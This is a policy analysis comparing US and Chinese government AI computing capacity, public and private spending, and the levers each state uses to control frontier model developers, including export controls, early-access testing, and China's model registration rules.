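Researchers often compare data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The usual method, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, is to divide a chip's 8-bit speed by that of an H100. An H100 does about one petaflops at 16 bits, so for the chips in most of today's data centers, 1,000 H100-equivalents are roughly one exaflops at that precision.

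| Site | Owner | Speed at 16 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,100 exaflops | Operating |
| Solstice, Illinois | DOE and company partners | 400 exaflops | Planned |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 80 exaflops | Operating |
| El Capitan, California | DOE | 44 exaflops | Operating |
| Equinox, Illinois | DOE and company partners | 25 exaflops | Being installed in May 2026 |

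Colossus 2 belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which also owns the original Colossus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion and lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor among its users. The site has 1.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power, about half the official total for China.

Colossus 2 now ranks second in power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It can supply 946 megawatts to its computers, compared with 1,037 at a data center that Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 824 at OpenAI's third-ranked site in Abilene, Texas.

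The best-studied Chinese site is Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to count the site's cooling units and estimate how much heat they could remove. From this it works out how much power the computers could draw and how many chips Huawei had probably installed. The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

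That estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye also found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none that comes close to the leading American sites.

Horinger is in one of the government's designated data center clusters, but Huawei owns the chips. Facilities with closer ties to the state seem to be smaller. The main node of the National Supercomputing Internet, in Zhengzhou, has 60,000 Chinese accelerators. If they were as fast as the Ascend 910C, the node would have about 45 exaflops, almost the same as El Capitan. A training cluster in Shenzhen that DIGITIMES described has 10,000 of the Huawei chips, or about 8 exaflops. DIGITIMES noted that even at this size, cooling and connecting the chips reliably for a long training run was as challenging as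 their speed.

### The public share of large clusters

Governments used to own a much larger share of the world's AI computing. According to Pilz and colleagues, the share belonging to governments, universities and mixed partnerships fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to 20 percent in 2025, while the companies' share doubled.

Their data end in early 2025, but the gap between the largest government and company machines kept growing. El Capitan had 22 percent of the performance of the largest company system in March 2025, but only about 4 percent in August 2026. Its share fell because companies kept building larger systems. Since August 2024, every data center to hold the performance record had been operated by a company, and Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months.

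Solstice could briefly reverse the trend. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. If Solstice opened by then, it would have 22 percent of Colossus 2's computing power at 16-bit precision, the same ratio as El Capitan two years earlier. If the record kept doubling every seven months, a 14-month delay would reduce the ratio to between 5 and 6 percent.

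No comparable series exists for public ownership in China. The country had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, and 52 by June 2026. But many of the owners are state telecom carriers or companies with mixed ownership, so the public share depends on how one classifies them.

### China's total and its 2030 target

China has two official totals for its computing capacity at the end of June 2026. MIIT reported 2,185 exaflops. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that in August the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave a total of 2,400 exaflops, up 50.9 percent since the end of 2025. That growth rate implies a December total of about 1,590 exaflops, which matches the National Data Administration's 16-bit figure for that month, so the two June totals probably use the same precision but count different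 machines. The gap of 215 exaflops is more than twice Horinger's capacity.

The computing capacity that MIIT reports rose by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, an increase of about 1,400 exaflops. Huawei's chips can explain less than half of this increase. The company made about 800,000 accelerators in 2025, which would have added only about 600 exaflops even if all of them had been 910Cs. The rest must have come from other Chinese companies' chips, foreign chips or a broader count.

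MIIT's target of 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 implies much slower growth:

(9,800 ÷ 2,185)^(1 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 1.40, or about 40 percent a year

At the recent pace, China would reach the target by the end of 2027. MIIT may have chosen a target it was confident of exceeding. It may also expect chips to remain scarce or growth to slow as the total gets larger.

Worldwide growth has been much faster than 40 percent. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept growing at that rate, the world's installed capacity would eventually grow as fast, and China's share would shrink even if the country met its target.

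China's target also looks small compared with the output of one American company, Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At 2.5 petaflops each, those chips would add almost 15,000 exaflops in a year, about 50% more than the total China plans to have by the end of 2030.

### Public budgets and company investment

The US government spends very little on AI computing compared with American companies. The largest budget figure reported for the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is $5 billion, which covers several years and includes much besides computers (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Trivium China expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $760 billion in 2026, a rate at which they would spend $5 billion in less than two and a half days.

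Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspent China's four largest by about eight to one on AI infrastructure. At that ratio, the $760 billion in American spending would imply about $95 billion for the four Chinese companies.

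| Source of money | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| US government, Genesis Mission | Under $5 billion |
| Largest American cloud companies | $760 billion |
| Chinese state, under the 2 trillion yuan draft | $59 billion, if the government adopts it |
| Four largest Chinese technology companies | $95 billion |

These figures cover different things, since the companies' budgets include some ordinary cloud computing and the Chinese draft would also draw on bank loans and private money. Still, the difference between the countries is large. Genesis adds less than 1 percent to what American companies spend, while the Chinese draft would equal more than half of what the four Chinese companies spend.

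Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies may rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own, which would let them invest less. Ma also thinks Beijing wants data centers to use up surplus solar and wind power, since its latest energy plan treats computing as a source of electricity demand. Some Chinese spending on computing would then make sense as energy policy even if the AI business disappointed.

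The American lead in spending depends on companies' ability to keep raising money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put investment in AI infrastructure at 1.4 percent of US economic output in early 2026, twice the earlier share. It also found that five of the companies investing the most were on course to spend more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, so they would have to borrow or use savings. If investors became less willing to lend to them, the public share of AI computing could rise without any new government program.

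### Why money buys less computing in China

Computing power costs far more in China. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 works out to about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of 81,000 H100-equivalents at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 each. Colossus 2 also gets around 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt. Cheap electricity in Inner Mongolia lowers the power bill but doesn't make up for slower, less efficient chips.

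At Horinger's cost per unit, the draft's $59 billion a year would buy about 750,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 in 2026. The state program would need about 85 percent of that output, and private companies want the same chips. Shilov reported that Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. Rival Chinese chipmakers can fill part of the gap, but more state money would add few chips in the short run, though it would help some Chinese buyers outbid others.

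US export controls restrict China's chip supply most directly by limiting sales of advanced Nvidia chips. They also keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of Chinese factories. Epoch AI reports that the best process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC will use to make Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

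Memory is currently an even tighter limit. An AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Huawei's main chip in 2025 used Korean HBM and TSMC processors, many of them from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Huawei is using slower memory that is easier to get for half of its 2026 production. It designed those chips mainly for processing users' prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than other stages of running a model.

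*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. If Huawei also had smuggled memory equal to ten times China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

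Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips so closely that they can work almost like one large computer. Nvidia's equivalent joins 72. Linking more chips makes it easier to train large models on slow ones, but it uses more power and doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can produce.

A change in US policy could have a much larger effect. If the United States allowed the export of three million H200s, China would gain more AI computing than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processor speed, about one petaflops, so three million would provide about 3,000 exaflops, more than China's total in June 2026.

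Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips without importing them. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026) cites a forecast that this remote capacity will grow from one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The official total presumably excludes it, because the machines are outside China. In November the US government moved to restrict rented and smuggled chips, according to *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). If that succeeds, Chinese developers will depend more on domestic clusters, and therefore on the carriers, funds and local governments that help pay for them.

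### Could either state train a frontier model today?

A frontier developer doesn't need a whole site for one training run, since it can divide the machines among many jobs. Suppose a company trains its next model on a fifth of Colossus 2 for three months. That is 220 exaflops at 16 bits, and the same run would take roughly this long on other machines if they worked equally efficiently:

| Machine | Time for the same run |
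|---|---|
| Solstice, as planned | 7 weeks |
| Horinger | 8 months |
| El Capitan | 15 months |
| Equinox | 26 months |

El Capitan could finish such a run, but if the recent trend continued, the largest company site would have grown more than fourfold in the meantime. The resulting model would probably be good but a generation or more behind. DOE would also have to divert its main weapons computer from its normal work for over a year, leaving little capacity for the many smaller experiments that developers run before they commit to a design.

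Solstice would give DOE enough hardware for a model of this size, provided that DOE could use most of the machine rather than leave it to partners. The department would still need people who know how to train such a model, and most of them work for the AI companies.

The closest evidence in China comes from Meituan, a private company best known for food delivery, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the chips were similar to the 910C, the cluster had about 38 exaflops, less than the Zhengzhou node might have. If so, a state institute could probably train a model of the same size on public machines.

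Competing with the best American models would be much harder. The first cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators, which began operating in August 2026, would have about 76 exaflops on the same assumption and need almost nine months for the example run. Huawei's software also uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's software does, so the run would probably take even longer. The Chinese state could shorten the run by taking over several large sites with the same chips and fast links between them, but private developers would lose the computing power they need for their own models.

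## How much control does each government have over frontier model developers?

Both governments have considerable control over frontier developers, and they gained most of it without paying for the models. The US government has interrupted one company's release and delayed another's. The Chinese government decides which models companies may offer to the public, which foreign chips they may buy and, in some cases, whether their staff may travel. There is no public evidence that either government has told a private company which frontier model to train.

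Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that government control over a developer depends little on funding. The company promised free access to its models for the Genesis Mission. That same year, the Defense Department blacklisted it, the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models, and the National Security Agency reportedly asked it to pause some of its research.

### American defense contracts

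In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI was to develop prototypes of frontier AI for combat and office work, according to the department's notice. A prototype can be an application built on an existing model, and the department did not publish specifications for a new model. Even the full $200 million would be less than 3 percent of the value of the hardware in xAI's first Colossus supercomputer.

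The contract with Anthropic led to a dispute over how the military could use Claude, the company's model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Axios reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the military's needs by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to put defense orders first.

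Hegseth instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk.

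By then the Pentagon had other suppliers. On May 1 it announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks, DefenseScoop (2026) reported: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) found that some were still settling the details. According to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, Claude had at first been the only model available on those networks, and the companies accepted "any lawful use", the standard Anthropic had resisted.

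The department was negotiating over use, which is hard to separate from training. A model refuses some requests because its developer trained it to, so a customer that insists on being able to use it for any lawful purpose may also be asking the developer to change its post-training.

### Shares in Intel, and perhaps in model developers

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money that Intel was already due to receive in federal grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It has made similar deals with smaller suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in the rare-earth producer MP Materials, and in December the Commerce Department planned to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which develops lasers for making chips.

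None of these companies develops frontier models, but on June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposal in which OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Anthropic was not taking part. A donated stake would make the government a part-owner of a frontier developer without adding to the company's training budget. The government's control would depend on the stake's voting rights, and the idea was still only a proposal in June.

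### The June 2026 order on early access

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The testing body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up this process:

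1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
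5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order calls the arrangement voluntary and rules out using it to create a mandatory license for new models. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the framework was still secret in October. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether a developer that took part could still share its models with foreign governments.

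### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, a week after the order, and gave the closely related Mythos 5 to a limited group. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States.

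Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, even though the letter did not ban Americans from using them. The company could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones at that scale.

Officials and Anthropic have given different reasons for the letter:

- Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to the copy described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.
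- Anthropic said officials had told it about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards against finding software vulnerabilities. It said the method had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find.
- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company replied that officials had first asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details.

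The first two are consistent with each other, because a jailbreak would make the model more useful to a foreign intelligence service. The third is based on accounts from unnamed people who contradict each other.

Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies from a 2018 export control law, and an export control expert told Reuters that it was the first such use. Commerce often sends private letters of this kind, but usually about sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

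Experts also doubted that the law covers remote access. When a customer in Germany sends Fable a question, the answer goes to Germany, but the model's parameters stay on the server. Anthropic negotiated with the government and had both models available again in less than three weeks, which left the legal question unresolved.

Lutnick first let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to techpartner.news'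 *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### Is early access really voluntary?

On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked it not to release the model to everyone yet. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary program into licensing in practice. Conner wrote both that article and the Lawfare piece, so they are not independent. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank with very different politics from the Center's, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

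The government's account partly supports them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risk, and that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

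Still, a license normally has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Developers know that Commerce may stop a release, but they can't look up the standard their models have to meet. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block a mandatory system that had no legal basis. But a company with a billion-dollar product may prefer a two-week delay to a lawsuit, so the government can have a lot of control even if its legal position is weak.

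Some delays may never have become public. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than outsiders knew and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei did not name them, so they may be only Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, or they may include others.

### The NSA's request to pause research

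On December 3, 2026, the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted the companies to limit any later work to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request by the next day, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

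VandeHei gave a similar account three days later. The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries on December 5, announcing in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The statement did not mention a pause. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering limits on such research, so the policy may not have been settled yet.

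If the reports are right, the NSA's request went further than the June order. The order deals with finished or nearly finished models, while the NSA asked companies to stop investigating a subject. No report describes a penalty for refusing, but after the June letter, a developer might not have felt entirely free to refuse.

### China's rules for releasing models

China published rules controlling model releases earlier than the United States did. Since August 15, 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have needed a security assessment and a registration. In practice, this requirement covers general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

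A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 shows what the regulator looks for. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable questions. The topics include national security, challenges to the socialist system, discrimination and privacy.

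A developer can't pass China's review of public models by blocking every sensitive word, because the model would then refuse too many harmless questions. It has to filter its training data, adjust the model in post-training or add a separate filter. The Chinese state therefore influences how public models behave, but the rules leave their size, design and abilities to the developer. The nearest American equivalent is Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which sets conditions only for the language models that federal agencies buy.

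### Permission to buy foreign chips

Chinese developers also need their government's consent to buy many foreign accelerators. Officials have banned foreign chips from state-funded data centers and have intervened in private purchases too. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China.

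Chinese officials can also approve purchases case by case. In January 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had received permission to buy more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and that DeepSeek had permission as well. The NDRC was still working out the conditions. The reports relied on unnamed people, and the permissions don't show that any chips were delivered.

That many H200s would provide about as much computing power at 16-bit precision as the planned Solstice. For a developer short of chips, such a permit could easily matter more than a state investor's money. The permit also lets officials ask for something in return, such as buying a certain number of Chinese chips.

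### Staff travel and foreign deals

The evidence that China restricts AI workers' travel comes mostly from journalists' unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterward. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. It is unclear how many people such restrictions cover, or whether the passport rule came from the government or the company.

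The best-documented case is Manus, a company that Chinese entrepreneurs founded and later moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal in January 2026, and the Financial Times reported in March that two of the founders could not leave China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

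Manus was not a frontier developer, because its AI agents ran on other companies' models. But the founders of DeepSeek or Moonshot can infer from the decision that moving a company abroad may not put it outside Beijing's control. The decision also limits their choice of investors and buyers, which makes Chinese funding, including state funding, more important to them.

### Party organizations and meetings with leaders

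The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for the organization's activities. The party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major matters, while the formal role of a party organization in a private company is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law.

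Every large Chinese AI developer very probably has a Communist Party organization, but its role in decisions about AI models is harder to establish. A party committee could pass on the government's wishes or report on the management, but no published case shows one choosing a training run. Its influence may also depend on who sits on it, since a committee led by a senior executive already has access to the company's decisions.

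Chinese leaders also meet founders directly. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day the company released its R1 model, and another with President Xi Jinping on February 17. Official accounts describe general encouragement for private business and contain no instructions about models. Such meetings let officials make requests and let founders ask for chips or easier rules. American leaders hold such meetings too. Trump spoke with Altman at the G7 summit in France on June 17, 2026, five days after the letter to Anthropic and nine days before OpenAI limited its own release.

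### Where the levers belong on the scale

Most of these levers are forms of regulation and don't belong on the scale of state support:

| Lever | Place on the scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US defense contracts | Second form, buying AI | Documented; full terms mostly unpublished |
| US stake in Intel | Fourth form, but in a chipmaker | Documented |
| US stakes in model developers | Fourth form, if they happen | Proposal |
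| Blacklisting of Anthropic | Regulation through purchasing | Documented in court |
| Early access to US models | Regulation, officially voluntary | Order published; framework secret |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Regulation | Documented |
| NSA request on cryptography | Informal regulation | Unnamed sources |
| Chinese model registration | Regulation | Documented |
| Chinese limits on buying foreign chips | Regulation | Partly documented; private approvals from unnamed sources |
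| Chinese limits on travel | Regulation | Mostly unnamed sources |
| Chinese limits on foreign deals | Regulation | Documented for Manus |
| Party organizations | Informal regulation | Formal role documented; influence on models inferred |
| Leaders' meetings with founders | Informal regulation at most | Meetings documented; influence inferred |

Chinese officials have much more influence over DeepSeek through its chip purchases than through state investors' nearly voteless shares.

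### Has a government told a company what to train?

In the United States, the closest known case to the government commissioning a new frontier model is Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. The threat concerned changes to an existing model, and he didn't carry it out. Anthropic had already made special versions of Claude for national security agencies, which it announced in June 2025. It said it had used feedback from those agencies and that the models refused less often when working with classified material. A government customer thus influenced a model's training, but Anthropic described these models as versions of Claude and did not say the government had commissioned a new frontier model.

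In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

Chinese officials seem to have intervened most in developers' choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. If the report is accurate, officials influenced DeepSeek's choice of hardware and delayed the model, but DeepSeek could still switch chips when Ascend proved impractical for training.

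In February 2024 the agency that supervises companies owned by China's central government told them to speed up their work on AI. That September China Telecom, one of those companies, announced that it had trained a general-purpose model with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. This case is close to the fifth form, but the agency's instruction was general, and the model was not among the world's best.

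Both governments can give developers secret orders. Defense agencies can classify their contracts, and Chinese officials often instruct companies in private. A frontier training run is harder to hide than a contract because it needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but satellite images of a data center can't show who decided what its owner trains there.

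## Is rivalry driving both governments toward state-run AI projects?

Rivalry explains part of what the two governments are doing, above all China's effort to replace American chips. It explains much less about their science and computing programs, most of which grew out of older plans and domestic needs. Since 2024, American advisers and writers have called for a state-run project to build the world's most capable AI, but there is no public evidence that either government has started one.

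### Who reacted to whom?

In the Genesis order, Trump wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The order does not mention China, but American officials have since been more direct. At a hearing in July 2026, House science committee chair Brian Babin warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority, according to the IANS news agency's report *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

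In a plan for reforming American research published the same week, the White House wrote that the United States had never faced technological competition on this scale during the Cold War, according to 愛傳媒's *美中科技戰全面升級！美砸逾50億美元啟動「創世紀任務」 體制80年最大變革對決中國* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

If one government were mainly reacting to the other, its decisions should follow the other's closely. These are some of the main dates:

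| Date | Country | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | China | First institute for "AI for science" opens in Beijing |
| February 2022 | China | East Data, West Computing begins |
| March 2023 | China | Science ministry and national science foundation launch a program for AI-driven research |
| 2023 | China | National Supercomputing Internet begins |
| August 2025 | China | "AI+" initiative |
| November 24, 2025 | United States | Genesis Mission |
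| December 23, 2025 | China | Research agent opens on the Supercomputing Internet |

The Star presented Genesis as Washington's answer to AI+, and the Chinese agent as a challenge to Genesis. The dates fit this account but are weak evidence for it. Developers could hardly have built an agent for nearly 100 scientific tasks in the 29 days after Trump signed the Genesis order, though they may have timed its launch or publicity with Genesis in mind. Genesis also reused many existing DOE projects, so it can't have been purely a response to AI+, which came only three months earlier.

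The evidence of a reaction is much stronger for chips. China had wanted its own chip industry since at least 2014, when it started its Big Fund, but the broad export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 made that goal urgent. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and a concentrated national effort on advanced chips and basic software. China then restricted foreign chips in its data centers, which gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and reduced the influence Washington has from controlling supply.

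Each country also borrows ideas from the other. *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026) reports that the Chinese materials scientist Xie Jianxin has credited the American Materials Genome Initiative with drawing attention to data-driven research in his field. More recently, much of the borrowing has gone the other way. After studying how China collects industrial data, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers in August 2026 to write a national data strategy. Its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, called this the commission's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which cited Reuters.

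In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It found that American businesses already use them widely and that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the same price. Its first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". Genesis-Science-1 could become such an alternative, although DOE and Arcee announced it four months earlier.

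Chinese analysts also follow the American program, Genesis, closely. Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026) describes it as a major effort to unify American research, and the business site Huxiu (2026) published a commentary comparing it to the Manhattan Project. These publications show interest in Genesis, but not that it changed any Chinese government decision.

The American budget is good evidence against rivalry as the main cause, because budgets determined by fear of China would probably look very different. McKenzie reported at the launch that officials compared Genesis in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US economic output, a share that would be about $130 billion a year today. The whole federal commitment to Genesis is $5 billion over several years. Congress also refused to fund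 DOE's new AI office, and Trump proposed deep cuts to other research while warning that China was catching up.

### The domestic reasons

The US government would probably still want much of Genesis if China were not a rival. In its July plan, the White House complains that American scientists spend too much time on grant applications and administrative reviews, and that young researchers struggle to get support. These problems would exist without China. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* that the administration wanted to change who receives research money as well as restore America's lead. Zhang reported that Gil has described his own aim as an "Internet of Science".

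The race with China may still help the program win political support. A member of Congress with little interest in better laboratory software may support the program to stay ahead of China. The White House used both arguments in its fact sheet on the launch, promising faster research and a way to "win and stay ahead in the AI race".

Chinese scientists promoted AI for science before officials made it a national program. The mathematician E Weinan coined the term in 2018, according to Goodrich. Some of the fields it serves were already growing quickly. China's national science foundation quadrupled its funding for engineering and materials science between 2008 and 2019, to about $280 million a year. Better batteries, alloys and fusion experiments would be useful to Chinese industry regardless of what the United States did.

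East Data, West Computing serves local interests by bringing investment to poorer western provinces and using their surplus wind and solar power. The 60,000-chip science cluster in Zhengzhou gives Henan province a prominent technology project and Sugon a large customer for Chinese hardware. Such local interests can keep a program going even when the national case for it is weak.

Support for chipmakers is harder to classify. Any large country might subsidize chip factories for the jobs and exports. But China would have much less reason to make its AI developers use slower domestic chips if it trusted the United States to keep selling better ones.

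### The case for a state-run frontier project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most prominent official proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities across all cognitive domains.

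The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for frontier training with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. These companies, rather than civil servants, would do most of the work of building the system. The commission also asked for a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before lower-rated ones.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument the same year in *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, officials see increasingly alarming demonstrations of AI, conclude that the technology will decide the military balance, and bring the leading companies together. A few hundred researchers then move to a secure site. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing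 or Lockheed Martin, and thought outright nationalization possible but unnecessary.

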